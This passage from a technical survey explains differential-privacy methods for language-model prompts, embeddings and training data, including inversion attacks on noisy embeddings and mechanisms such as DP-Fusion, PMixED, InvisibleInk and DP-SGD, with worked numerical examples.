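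Another defence is that a text is safer in a large collection. In their 2025 paper, Meisenbacher and Matthes tested this on rewritten reviews from Trustpilot, a consumer review site. They swapped one rewritten review at a time for its original, and counted how many of the other rewritten reviews were more similar to the removed version than the original was. With DP-Prompt at its strictest setting, the original ranked 521st on average in a collection of about 37,000 reviews and 1,045th in one of about 366,000, so the number of closer matches doubled while the collection grew tenfold. A larger collection also gives the attacker more examples to learn from. On Yelp reviews by 50 authors, the adaptive attacker's score rose from 3.5 with a tenth of the reviews to 19.6 with all of them. The defence applies when someone publishes a large collection of texts by many people, but not when a user sends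 prompts to a chatbot, because the provider already knows which account sent each one.

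## Adding noise to embeddings or to the model's answer

Clipped logits give every pair of texts the same protection. A guarantee that depends on distance needs the model's Lipschitz constant. For a model C that turns an input vector x into an output vector C(x), this is the smallest number μ for which

‖C(x) − C(x′)‖ ≤ μ · ‖x − x′‖

holds for all x and x′. Inputs a distance d apart then give outputs at most μd apart, and anyone who knows μ can choose enough noise to cover that gap.

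### Inference Privacy

Tian and Tandon (2024), in *Inference Privacy*, used this idea to protect what a user sends to a trained model. Their definition adds a radius α. A mechanism M satisfies it if, for all inputs x and x′ at most α apart and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

If the radius α is infinite, this is local DP. If α is finite, all pairs within α of each other get the same limit, however close they are. Pairs further apart get a limit by chaining steps of length at most α along the straight line between them. A pair β apart needs β/α steps, rounded up, and each step adds ε to the exponent.

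Metric DP is stricter than Inference Privacy, which Tian and Tandon call a more robust generalisation of it. Any mechanism that satisfies metric DP with parameter ε/α also satisfies Inference Privacy, but the reverse is not always true. Suppose α = 1 and ε = 0.5. For two inputs 0.1 apart, Inference Privacy permits a probability ratio of 1.65, while metric DP permits only 1.05. The difference grows when a program splits a prompt into ten parts and treats each separately. Under Inference Privacy, each part adds 0.5 to the bound on privacy loss, however little it changes, for a total of 5. Under metric DP, the bound depends on how far the parts change, so if the ten changes add up to a distance of 1, the total is 0.5.

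When the inputs are words, a radius can also be too small to include any other word. In the 100-dimensional GloVe table, a word and its nearest neighbour are about 2.8 apart on average, so a radius of 1 would leave a typical word with no other word to be compared with.

### How much noise a model needs

Suppose the model's output is a list of k numbers, and we measure distances by adding up the absolute differences between coordinates. We add independent Laplace noise of scale b to each number. The probability density of seeing y is then proportional to e^(−‖y − C(x)‖/b). If the true input were x′ instead, the triangle inequality limits the change in ‖y − C(x)‖ to ‖C(x) − C(x′)‖, which is at most μd. The density therefore changes by a factor of at most

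e^(μd/b).

For this to be no more than e^ε at distance α, the scale has to be

b = μα/ε.

With this scale, the factor at any distance d is at most e^(εd/α), so the mechanism also satisfies metric DP with parameter ε/α.

With α = 0.5 and ε = 1, a model with μ = 1 needs noise of scale 0.5, and a model with μ = 20 needs noise of scale 10. The scale is also the average size of the noise. If two output scores are 2 apart, noise of scale 0.5 reverses their order about 3% of the time, while noise of scale 10 reverses it 45% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. Keeping the scale at 0.5 for the second model would keep the answer useful but raise the permitted ratio at distance α from e to e^20, or nearly half a billion.

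A more sensitive model needs more noise because its answers to two similar inputs are further apart. In one sentence, Tian and Tandon mistakenly assign the larger noise to the less sensitive model, but their theorem and a later passage agree with the derivation above.

A program can also add noise to the input x before passing it to the model. This requires no knowledge of the model, because passing x along unchanged has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and everything the model does afterwards is post-processing. If the program runs on the user's device, it also hides the input from the provider, which noise on the answer can't do.

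Tian and Tandon tested both methods on image classification. One network, built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, sorted small photographs into ten categories with 71.6% accuracy when the noise was negligible. At ε = 1 and the second-largest radius tested, it scored 60.6% with noise on the output and 12.5% with noise on the input, compared with 10% for guessing. An ordinary network scored about 95% with negligible noise, but its Lipschitz constant was too large for output noise to be practical. Making a network smooth enough for output noise therefore lowered its accuracy by more than 20 points even when the noise was negligible. After extra training on noisy images, the ordinary network scored 67.3% with noise on the input at the same ε and radius.

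### Smooth logits and random sampling

A language model that samples its tokens may not need any added noise. Suppose each logit changes by at most L times the distance d between two private texts, whatever the model has already written. By the same argument as for clipped logits, with Ld in place of the clipping width C, the probability of any token then changes by a factor of at most

e^(2Ld/T).

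This is metric DP with parameter 2L/T per token. If the program also clips, the smaller of the distance-based limit and the clipping limit applies. If L = 20 and the clipping width is 26.71, the value Meisenbacher and Matthes used, the distance-based limit is smaller only for texts less than about 1.3 apart.

The limits for each token multiply over an answer. With L = 1, T = 1 and two texts 0.1 apart, the permitted ratio is 1.22 for one token and e^20 for 100 tokens. If L is 20 instead, the ratio is 55 for a single token.

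It is harder to find a useful value of L for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its central operation, self-attention, replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the text. The weights are computed from exponentials of dot products, so they also depend on those vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

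For example, suppose each vector is a single number, all the learned weights are 1, and the last token is at 0, after tokens at s and −s. The last token gives all three equal attention weights, so its output is 0. If it increases by a tiny amount t, the attention weight on s rises and the weight on −s falls, and the output becomes about (2s² + 1)t/3. The slope is 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100.

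Real models rescale their vectors before each attention step, which bounds the vectors' size and makes a finite constant possible. But a safe constant for the whole model is normally the product of its layers' constants. With 28 layers and a constant of only 2 per layer, that product is about 268 million. The constant around a typical prompt may be far smaller, and Tian and Tandon suggest using such local constants to reduce the noise. This needs care because a noise level calculated from the private input can reveal something about it, as the output range did in Prεεmpt's money function.

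Even if L could be calculated perfectly, privacy would still conflict with usefulness. For example, one medical note might say that a patient is allergic to penicillin and another that she is not. A doctor asks whether she can take amoxicillin, a related drug. A good model might begin its answer with "No" 99% of the time for the first note and 1% of the time for the second. The probability ratio is 99, so metric DP requires ε times the distance between the notes to be at least ln 99, or about 4.6. If the notes are only 0.1 apart because they differ by one word, ε must be at least about 46 per unit of distance. A smaller ε would force the model to give the wrong answer more often for at least one of the notes.

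Rounding errors can also change an answer's wording. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) compared 100 answers from a small Llama model with the answers it gave when its calculations contained tiny rounding errors. The errors averaged about 0.0002, yet 33 of the 100 answers changed, although their meaning stayed nearly the same. The model ran at temperature zero, where 2L/T is infinite, so it always chose the top-scoring token. When two tokens were almost tied, a tiny error could swap their order and change the rest of the answer. Sampling at a higher temperature reduces the effect of near-ties, but it can't help with the penicillin question.

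### Sending noisy vectors to a remote model

One way to hide a prompt from the provider is to run the first few layers of a model on the user's device, add noise to the resulting vectors, and send the noisy vectors to the provider, which runs the remaining layers. The usual attacker is an honest-but-curious provider that knows the model and tries to recover the prompt from the vectors.

Laplace noise of the kind used for words would give metric DP here, but many systems use Gaussian noise, which does not. If two vectors are d apart, the logarithm of the probability ratio can grow without limit as the noise lands further out, so no finite ε holds for every output. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*, introduced Rényi-metric DP to analyse Gaussian noise in spaces with many dimensions. A Rényi guarantee limits an average over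 outputs instead of the worst case. The Rényi divergence of order a between distributions P and Q is

(1/(a − 1)) · ln E[(P(y)/Q(y))^a],

where the average is over outputs y drawn from Q. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, it works out at

a·d²/(2σ²).

The leak therefore depends on the distance between the inputs, as in metric DP, but it grows with the square of that distance, so doubling the distance quadruples the divergence. Divergences from independent releases add up. An attacker choosing between two equally likely vectors a distance d apart can succeed with probability at most Φ(d/2σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This limit is 69% when the vectors are σ apart and 99.4% when they are 5σ apart.

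*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) measured what an attacker can recover in practice. The table shows its results for LLaMA-2-7B on airline reviews. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A perplexity of 10 is roughly equivalent to guessing among 10 equally likely tokens.

| σ of the Gaussian noise | Tokens recovered | Perplexity |
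|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0% | 17.6 |
| 0.1 | 83.5% | 18.9 |
| 0.2 | 79.3% | 75.2 |
| 0.5 | 31.5% | 2,958 |
| 1.0 | 2.0% | 6,961 |

At σ = 0.2, the model's predictions are already much worse, but the attacker still recovers nearly four tokens in five. Noise strong enough to hide most of the tokens makes the model useless. Laplace noise does no better. At the same setting of 0.2, it leaves 69% of tokens recoverable and raises the perplexity to 299. Another comparison in the same paper gives somewhat different figures for these reviews, with 17% of tokens recovered and a perplexity of 2,537 at σ = 0.5, but the pattern is the same.

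The number of dimensions helps explain why the attacker does so well. Each vector in this model has 4,096 coordinates. If the vectors for two tokens differ by 0.05 in every coordinate, noise with σ = 0.2 is four times as large as each difference, but the distance between the vectors is 0.05 × √4,096 = 3.2, or 16 times σ. An attacker choosing between these two tokens would be wrong less than once in a trillion tries. The attacker also trains on noisy vectors, whereas the provider's layers learned only from clean ones, which is probably why noise degrades the model's performance before the attacker's.

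Running more layers on the device doesn't solve the problem. Without noise, Noorbakhsh and colleagues recovered 85% of the tokens in medical questions when the device ran four layers, and 81% when it ran sixteen.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues' own defence adds small trained networks that pass each vector through a bottleneck of as few as 256 numbers. It has no differential privacy guarantee, and the results vary by subject. On legal documents, a newly trained attacker recovered 54% of tokens at a perplexity of 12 under this defence, compared with 86% at a perplexity of 17 under light Laplace noise. On airline reviews, the attacker recovered 63% at a perplexity of 90 under the new defence and 65% at a perplexity of 75 under the noise, so the defence had no clear advantage. The paper's comparison of defences lists 51% for the reviews, but its main results attribute that figure to the adversary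 trained alongside the defence. The paper also shows that such an adversary can understate how much a new attacker would recover. In a different design, which added a learned correction to each vector, recovery by the adversary used in training fell to about 50%, but a newly trained attacker recovered more than 85%. The correction was reversible, so it had removed no information.

### Removing the noise from stored embeddings

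Search engines and document databases often store one embedding for a whole passage. The company that hosts the database, or anyone who steals it, can try to turn the embeddings back into text. A common defence adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to each coordinate, which hardly affects search but badly disrupts the standard attack, Vec2Text.

Vec2Text guesses a text, obtains its embedding, compares it with the target embedding and corrects the guess. When the embedding service adds noise, both embeddings are noisy. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) calculated that with 768 coordinates, the noise has a length of about 0.28 in one embedding and about 0.39 in the difference between two. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks, so the attack's corrections increasingly respond to noise.

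Their attack first trains a network to clean the vectors. The attacker can send its own texts to the noisy service but never sees a clean embedding, so it can't check the network's output against the right answer. It uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate instead. If y is a noisy vector with k coordinates and h(y) is the cleaned version, the quantity

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ²·div h(y) − kσ²

equals, on average, the squared distance between h(y) and the unseen clean vector. Here div h(y) adds up how strongly each output coordinate responds to the matching input coordinate. A network that returns y unchanged has a divergence of k, so its estimated error is kσ², which is exactly the expected squared length of the noise. Training lowers this estimate without any clean examples. The attacker does need to know σ, but ten embeddings of the same text are enough to estimate it to within about 1%.

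Wang and colleagues then trained Vec2Text on the cleaned vectors. This version's BLEU score, which measures shared sequences of words, was about 2.5 times that of ordinary Vec2Text on noisy vectors. Two other measures of overlap with the original text rose by 32% to 60%. Noise had greatly weakened ordinary Vec2Text, so these gains don't mean that the attack recovers most texts in full.

Cleaning the vectors is post-processing, so it breaks no guarantee. Under the Gaussian formula, noise with σ = 0.01 already allows an attacker to choose correctly 99.4% of the time between two embeddings only 0.05 apart. The noise had appeared to protect the text because the earlier attack handled noisy vectors badly.

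### Sending noisy tokens instead

*DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sends noisy text instead of vectors. It lets a user ask a remote model questions about a long private document. A program on the user's device runs each token of the document through the noisy-word mechanism. The provider receives the noisy document in pieces, and after each piece the model updates a short summary of what it has read. The model answers from the final piece and the last summary. The device then searches the answer for noisy phrases and restores the originals where the match is unambiguous.

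Everything the provider does is post-processing of the noisy document, so the metric DP guarantee covers the answer and any number of summaries. The question goes to the provider unchanged, so asking whether a medical file supports a diagnosis of lupus reveals a good deal, regardless of the noise added to the file. The restored answer contains private text, so it has to stay on the device and out of any follow-up question.

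At ε = 7, the system's answers contained the correct phrase for 76% of questions about documents of 7,000 tokens, and for 59% at 1.8 million tokens. When the underlying Qwen model was given the same noisy text directly, it was correct by the same measure for 48% of questions at 7,000 tokens, and it could not process more than 28,000 tokens. Most of the improvement came from the running summary. An existing summary method scored 73% at 7,000 tokens, and training on noisy text and restoring phrases added about 3 points.

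In a second test, the model had to find a single planted number in 32,000 tokens of noisy text. It succeeded 5% of the time at ε = 6, 42% at ε = 7 and 82% at ε = 8. This sharp rise fits Asghar and colleagues' finding that the noise either replaces a word with something unrelated or leaves it alone. The useful settings are therefore probably those that leave many of the original words unchanged. Liu and colleagues reported no inversion attack, so we don't know how much of the document a provider could recover at those settings. The formal limit is loose, because if a surname appears 100 times and an alternative surname is 3 units away, the exponent at ε = 7 is 2,100 (7 × 3 × 100).

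### Noise that trusted hardware removes

Batan Arachchige and colleagues keep the noise from damaging the answer by subtracting it later. In their system, SpliTEE, the prompt goes to a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the provider can't read. Running a Llama model entirely inside one took about 14 times as long as on an ordinary graphics chip, so SpliTEE sends the large matrix multiplications to a graphics chip, which the provider can observe.

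For a vector x and a matrix W, the protected processor draws noise η and sends x + η to the graphics chip, which returns W(x + η). The protected processor has already calculated Wη, so it subtracts this to get Wx. Nonlinear steps stay inside the protected processor because the noise would not cancel in them. The model took about 8.4 times as long this way as on the graphics chip alone. The subtraction is exact in principle, but rounding caused the tiny errors that changed a third of the answers at ε = 0.5. At ε = 10, all 100 answers were identical to the originals.

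The guarantee is a Gaussian form of DP rather than metric DP. Two prompts are neighbours if they differ in one token, whichever token replaces it. The guarantee needs no Lipschitz constant because the model rescales its vectors to a limited length before most of the multiplications, which limits the distance between any two vectors. Here ε is the largest distance between two neighbouring inputs, divided by σ, so at ε = 1 the best balanced guess from one noisy vector is right at most 69% of the time.

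But the graphics chip receives many noisy vectors from the same prompt. In Gaussian DP, the squares of the privacy parameters add up. With three different inputs per token in each of the 28 layers, a 100-token prompt produces 8,400 noisy vectors. If each has ε = 1, the total privacy parameter is √8,400 ≈ 92 before the model has written anything. At that level the guarantee permits near-certain guesses. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that they don't count these repeated releases, because doing so would require an overwhelming amount of noise. They rely instead on an attack to show that ε = 1 is safe.

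They trained a language model to reconstruct prompts from the vectors. Without noise, its reconstructions were 80% similar in meaning to the originals, and asking GPT-5.4 to tidy them up raised this to 90%. At ε = 1, the similarity was 5%, and tidying didn't help. The reconstructions shared fewer words with the true prompts than unrelated prompts shared with each other. The attack still failed at ε = 1,000, with 7% similarity, but succeeded at ε = 2,500, with 78%.

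The failure at 1,000 is a reason to doubt the attacker's strength. At the first layer, the vector for a token depends only on that token, and the provider knows the vector of every token in the vocabulary. It could match each noisy vector to the closest one in that list, without learning the connection from 1,800 training prompts. The result at ε = 1 is encouraging, but an attack that combines all the layers optimally might do considerably better.

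### Changing the model along with the prompt

AloePri, the system for which Lin and colleagues developed Rényi-metric DP, protects both the prompt and the answer from the company that runs the model. The user scrambles the vocabulary with a secret permutation, so that each token stands for another. The user then transforms the model's weights to match, adds Gaussian noise to help hide the permutation, and uploads the altered model. The company receives scrambled prompts and returns scrambled answers, which the user's device decodes. Because this requires access to the weights, it suits a hospital that rents computers to run an open model, but not a customer of a closed chatbot.

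In tests on a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, accuracy fell by no more than 3.5%, and several published attacks recovered fewer than 5% of tokens. Several earlier methods that disguised only the data reduced accuracy by more than 30%, and attackers could still recover over half the tokens. Lin and colleagues also proved that changing the weights and disguising the data together give a stronger guarantee than disguising the data alone.

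Much of the practical protection comes from the secret permutation, which works like a substitution cipher. Reusing it avoids the accumulation of fresh noise that weakened Prεεmpt over many prompts, but it also means that each token is always replaced by the same substitute. A provider can count how often each substitute appears and compare the counts with token frequencies in ordinary language. Lin and colleagues include this attack in their threat model, and it becomes more effective the longer the user keeps the same permutation.

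## Keeping answers close to those of a model without the secret

The systems in the last section hide a prompt from the company that runs the model. In other cases, the company is allowed to see the private material but the person reading the answer isn't. For example, a hospital might let patients describe their symptoms to a chatbot that draws on other patients' notes, but the answers mustn't reveal those notes. For each token of an answer, the hospital's software can run the model once with the notes and once without, and keep the probabilities it samples from close to those from the run without the notes. An answer that would have been almost as likely without the notes reveals little about them.

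These methods measure the distance between two output distributions, so they don't need a distance between texts. They give ordinary DP for whatever neighbour relation the designer chooses. For example, if two documents are neighbours when one has names where the other has blanks, every name gets the same protection, however similar the names are. The methods don't need a Lipschitz constant either, because the software measures the change in the output at each token instead of predicting it from the change in the input.

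### Mixing a private prediction with a public one

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, use this approach to paraphrase confidential documents. Their method has five steps.

1. A tagger marks the sensitive tokens and sorts them into m groups, such as names, dates and reference numbers.
2. The program makes a public version of the document, with an underscore in place of each sensitive token, and m private versions, each of which restores one group.
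3. The language model reads every version, together with the paraphrase so far, and predicts the next token. Call the prediction from the public version p₀ and the one from the version with group i pᵢ.
4. For each group, the program forms the mixture λpᵢ + (1 − λ)p₀ and finds the largest weight λ, between 0 and 1, that keeps the mixture within a limit r of p₀.
5. It averages the m mixtures, draws a token from the average, adds it to the paraphrase and returns to step 3.

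Step 4 uses the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is ln Σ P(y)²/Q(y) for distributions P and Q. The program calculates it in both directions and uses the larger value. The divergence never falls as λ rises, so the program can find the right weight by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

Suppose a document says that a patient has asthma, and the vocabulary has only three words.

| | asthma | illness | pain |
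|---|---|---|---|
| Public prediction | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Private prediction | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Mixture at r = 0.1 | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| Mixture at r = 0.01 | 24% | 47% | 29% |

The divergence of the mixture from the public prediction is ln(1 + 2.253λ²), where λ is the weight. With a limit of r = 0.1, weights of 0.5 and 0.25 give divergences of 0.45 and 0.13, which are too high, while 0.125 gives 0.03, which is allowed. The search converges to a weight of 0.216. At that weight the divergence in the other direction is 0.07, below the limit, so it doesn't restrict the weight further.

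Averaging over groups further reduces the secret's effect on the prediction. If there are eight groups and the other seven leave the public prediction unchanged, the probability of "asthma" is only 21.6% at r = 0.1.

### The total for a whole document

The limit r applies to one mixture and one token. For the whole paraphrase, Thareja and colleagues borrow a proof from PMixED, an earlier system for protecting training data. With m groups and n tokens, it gives

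ε = n · ln((m − 1 + e^(4r))/m) + ln(1/δ).

The last term converts a Rényi bound into (ε, δ)-DP. With eight groups, 900 tokens and a δ of one in 100,000, ε is about 16 at r = 0.01 and 65 at r = 0.1, close to the paper's range of 16 to 66. The paper prints the formula with 2r in the exponent and gives δ as one in 1,000, but neither fits the reported values.

The conversion contributes 11.5 of the ε of 16, and would do so even if the program ignored the secret completely. An ε this high therefore does not by itself show that the program gives almost no protection.

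The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that two mixtures within r of the public prediction are within 4r of each other. This is true if the limit holds at every Rényi order, with r growing in proportion to the order, but the program checks only one order. Suppose the public prediction gives a rare token a probability of 0.1%, one group's mixture gives it 1.1% and another's gives it 0.001%. Both mixtures are within 0.1 of the public prediction, but the divergence between them is about 2.6, far above the assumed maximum of 0.4. If seven of eight groups lower the token's probability this way, removing the eighth changes the output by 0.17, nearly three times what the formula allows.

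A different neighbour relation repairs the guarantee. When a group is absent, let the public prediction take its place in the average. The averages with and without the group then differ in only one of m terms, and the divergence per token is at most

ln((m − 1 + e^r)/m).

Over 900 tokens, this adds up to 1.1 at r = 0.01 and 11.8 at r = 0.1. Suppose an attacker tests whether a document contained a particular set of names or only blanks, and accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. At r = 0.01, the attacker can detect at most 18% of the documents that contained the names, while at r = 0.1 the bound doesn't rule out detecting all of them.

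### Guessing the missing words

Thareja and colleagues tested DP-Fusion on 100 cases from the European Court of Human Rights in which annotators had marked eight types of personal information. In their token-recovery game, the attacker knows the model's weights and sees the paraphrase and the original document with one group missing. The attacker must pick the missing group from five candidates, so a random guess is right 20% of the time. The main attack runs the model with each candidate and picks the one that best predicts the paraphrase.

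The table compares DP-Fusion with paraphrasing the original document, paraphrasing a redacted copy, and two earlier methods, DP-Prompt and DP-Decoding. DP-Prompt samples from clipped logits, and DP-Decoding mixes the model's prediction with equal probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The perplexity figures are for the original document, and lower is better.

| | Perplexity | Attack success |
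|---|---|---|
| Original document, no protection | 1.03 | 62.7% |
| Redacted document | 1.46 | 27.7% |
| DP-Fusion, r = 0.01 | 1.459 | 26.0% |
| DP-Fusion, r = 0.1 | 1.426 | 29.3% |
| DP-Prompt, temperature 0.75 | 4.26 | 56.7% |
| DP-Prompt, temperature 1.75 | 8.44 | 28.7% |
| DP-Decoding, 90% model | 3.96 | 66.0% |
| DP-Decoding, 10% model | 14.15 | 15.7% |

For similar attack success, DP-Fusion's perplexity is about one sixth of DP-Prompt's. DP-Fusion has this advantage over other methods with a DP guarantee because it mixes in a fluent prediction instead of random tokens. But redaction alone does almost as well as DP-Fusion. With three groups in each of 100 documents, the differences of two or three points in attack success could easily be due to chance. When GPT-4o mini judged which paraphrase kept more information, it chose DP-Fusion at r = 0.1 over the redacted version 56% of the time.

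The attack also uses the model's ordinary predictions. An attacker who knows the method could mount a stronger attack by recalculating the mixture for each candidate.

The benefit over redaction should be larger when a document contains more private text. Thareja and colleagues tested this on 181 clinical case reports in which 56% of the characters were private, putting all the sensitive tokens in one group. The redacted paraphrases had an average similarity to the originals of 0.50, compared with 0.84 for unprotected ones. DP-Fusion reached 0.83 at r = 10, and attacks succeeded 17% of the time on average, compared with 69% without protection. At r = 10, though, the formal guarantee provides almost no protection after a single token. The attacks also did worse than blind guessing against both DP-Fusion and redaction (12% success), so these results are weak evidence of what a better attack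 could recover.

### Missed items and related secrets

The guarantee covers only what the tagger marks. The best of three taggers found 96% of the names in the court cases, and the other two found 86% and 81%. When Thareja and colleagues used the best tagger in place of the hand-made labels, the average attack success on redacted documents rose from 28% to 51%, partly because the tagger was bad at finding reference numbers. For DP-Fusion with a single group and r = 0.01, attack success rose from 27% to 38%. DP-Fusion's advantage over redaction is hard to explain, because a missed item appears in both the public and private versions, and the limit keeps the output close to the public prediction. Tagging errors weakened protection more than raising r from 0.01 to 0.1 did.

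The analysis also assumes that revealing one group reveals nothing about another. In the court data, a date of birth and an age belong to different groups, but each reveals most of the other. If a document contains both, the bound for one group doesn't limit what a reader learns about the person's age from the two together. Unmarked text can also give a secret away. If "insulin" remains in the public version, hiding "diabetes" achieves little, whatever the value of r.

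The public version has one underscore per sensitive token, so it reveals the length of each secret. The guarantee therefore can't cover comparisons between secrets of different lengths, such as a two-token name and a five-token one. Word-by-word replacement has the same limitation.

DP-Fusion runs the model m + 1 times per token, where m is the number of groups, so eight groups require nine runs. The runs can happen in parallel, so they may add little delay even though they require much more computation.

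### Protecting training records through the answers

The same kind of comparison can protect a model's training records, an approach researchers call private prediction. It limits what the answers reveal but leaves the weights unprotected, so it works only if users can't download the model.

SubMix (Ginart, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) splits a private collection into parts, keeping each person's text in one part. It halves each part and fine-tunes a copy of a public model, GPT-2, on each half. If the two copies agree on the next token, their prediction probably doesn't depend on what any one person wrote, and SubMix gives it a large weight. If they disagree, one copy may have memorised something, and SubMix relies more on the public model. It then calculates how much the final distribution would change without each part and subtracts this from the part's privacy budget. Once any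 part's budget runs out, the public model answers all later queries.

On Wikipedia articles, the public model had a perplexity of 37.5, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 20.0. SubMix reached 26.9 over 1,024 tokens with a Rényi bound of 2, and needed about eight times the computation of a single model. In another test, a fine-tuned GPT-2 repeated secret numbers from its training data in at least 90% of attempts, and SubMix prevented this even with a bound of 100. But when SubMix switches to the public model depends on the private data, so the timing can reveal something about that data. Ginart and colleagues therefore offer a guarantee called operational privacy, which is looser than standard DP.

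*Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) avoids this problem by fixing the privacy loss of each token in advance. Its system, PMixED, splits the collection into 80 parts and trains a small add-on to GPT-2 for each. It mixes every private prediction with the public model's, as DP-Fusion later did, and samples from the average. It uses each add-on with a probability of 3% per token, because an attacker who doesn't know which ones contributed learns less. An average of 2.4 add-ons contribute to each token, and about 9% of tokens come from the public model alone.

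With ε = 8 for 1,024 tokens, PMixED had a perplexity of 32.0 on Wikipedia text, compared with 38.6 for the public model and 25.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. Its perplexity was about one point lower than that of a model trained with noise, even though PMixED's guarantee covers a whole part of the collection and the other model's covers a single sample. PMixED's proof has the gap described above. The same change of neighbour relation would repair it, though the resulting ε might differ.

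A limit of 1,024 tokens allows only about 800 English words, and if users might pool their answers, it has to cover all of them together. Spreading the same ε over 8,192 tokens raised PMixED's perplexity by only 1.6 points. But as the number of tokens grows, each one gets a smaller share of ε and the answers become more like those of the public model. A model with protection built into its weights can generate any number of tokens with the same ε.

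*Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way to make the privacy budget last longer. PMixED deducts the same worst-case amount for every token, even when the private and public predictions are nearly the same. AdaPMixED, the newer method, calculates the actual divergence between the outputs with and without each private model and bases the deduction on that. Because the deduction depends on the private data, nobody knows in advance how many tokens the budget will cover. In tests reported in *InvisibleInk*, the budget ran out after as few as 10 tokens when AdaPMixED used only eight private records.

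### Clipping what each record adds

Another way around the limit is to generate a collection of synthetic text once, under a fixed privacy budget. People can then use the text freely, because any later use is post-processing and consumes no more of the budget. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, say that fine-tuning with DP produces the best synthetic text when there is enough data and computing power. Private sampling from an existing model doesn't require changing its weights.

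To write one synthetic medical note, InvisibleInk runs the model separately on each of B real notes, and also with no real note. For each real note, it subtracts the public logits, which come from the run with no real note, from the private ones and clips every difference to between −C and C. It then averages the clipped differences, adds them to the public logits, and samples a token by the exponential mechanism.

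Replacing one real note with an empty text changes any logit by at most C/B. Over n tokens at temperature T, the Rényi divergence of order a is at most

a · nC²/(2B²T²).

For a 500-token note with ε = 10 and δ at one in a million, C/(BT) is about 0.07. One real note can therefore change a token's weight by at most about 8% before the program rescales the weights into probabilities. Each real note contributes to only one synthetic note, so writing more synthetic notes doesn't increase the privacy loss.

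InvisibleInk can also use top-k sampling without breaking the guarantee, because it builds the list of tokens to sample from using the public logits alone. It includes every token whose public logit is no more than 2C/B below the kth highest. This margin covers any token that a single record could have moved into the top k, and in practice it adds only about ten tokens.

The method runs the model B + 1 times per token. In tests on hospital discharge notes, a model with 1.1 billion parameters wrote 1,000 synthetic notes. Their score on MAUVE, a measure of how similar two collections of text are, was 72.0% at ε = 10 with seven real notes per synthetic note, and 75.0% with 31. An earlier method that clips the whole logit needed 127 real notes to reach 70.1%. However, the model scored 68.6% without any real notes, so most of the similarity came from its prior training. At ε = 1 with seven real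 notes, the score was 66.9%, lower than with none.

### PAC privacy

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) replaces DP with PAC privacy, which assumes that the secret comes from a known probability distribution and limits how much the output improves an attacker's chance of guessing it, on average over that distribution. DP makes no such assumption and must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, however unusual.

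The researchers start with 2,064 records, mostly Wikipedia articles, and form 128 overlapping subsets, with each record in exactly 64 of them. They train an add-on to GPT-2 on each subset and pick one subset at random as the real one. Each record has a one-half chance of being in the real subset. The attacker knows all the records and all 128 models, but not which subset is real. The method therefore protects a record's membership of the real subset, but not its presence in the whole collection.

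For each token, the public model chooses 200 candidates and each of the 128 models votes for one. If all the models agree, the program outputs that token without noise, because that choice reveals nothing about which model is real. Otherwise, the program adds noise to the real model's vote, with more noise when the models disagree more, and outputs the token with the highest noisy score. DP wouldn't allow the noiseless step, because a dataset outside the 128 might have led to a different token, making the probability ratio infinite.

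If each token has a budget of b, the mutual information between the secret and n tokens is at most bn. Mutual information measures how much the output reveals about the secret on average. An attacker guessing whether a record was in the real subset then succeeds with probability at most

1/2 + √(bn/2).

With b = 2⁻³² and a million tokens, this is 51.08%. At that setting, the method kept 74% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning when it chose top-scoring tokens and 84% when it sampled. All 128 models agreed on the top token at 83% of positions, which explains why the noise reduced accuracy so little. Running the models together took about five times as long per token as running one.

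Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also compared their method with PMixED, setting both so that a membership attack could succeed at most 73% of the time. With this protection, PAC privacy kept about 98% of its accuracy gain over the public model, whether the budget had to cover 100 tokens or a million. PMixED kept at most 56% of its gain over 100 tokens and 3% over a million. At a million tokens, 85% of its answers came from the public model alone. The small collection limited PMixED to 32 parts instead of its usual 80, which may have put it at a disadvantage. PMixED also gives the stronger guarantee, since its bound doesn't depend on how the data was chosen.

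A low success rate for membership attacks doesn't mean that private text stays hidden. The researchers planted test phrases in the collection, and when no model memorised them, they forced the 64 models whose subsets contained a phrase to vote for its secret token. With b = 2⁻¹⁶, the attacker could no longer tell whether the real subset contained the phrase. But the program still output the secret token about half the time in either case, because the noise could select any token that had received a vote. Under DP, with a neighbouring dataset that leaves the record out entirely, the program would have to output rarely any secret that only this record could supply.

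## Noise in training and tests for membership in the training data

Limiting what each answer reveals does not protect the model's weights. A developer who wants to publish the weights, or to answer an unlimited number of questions, can add noise during training instead. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD).

Ordinary training adjusts the weights in many small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one. A gradient is a vector with one number per adjustable weight, and it describes how the model's error on that example changes as the weights change. The software then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the average error. DP-SGD limits how much any one example can contribute:

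1. Pick a batch at random.
2. Calculate each example's gradient separately, and shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

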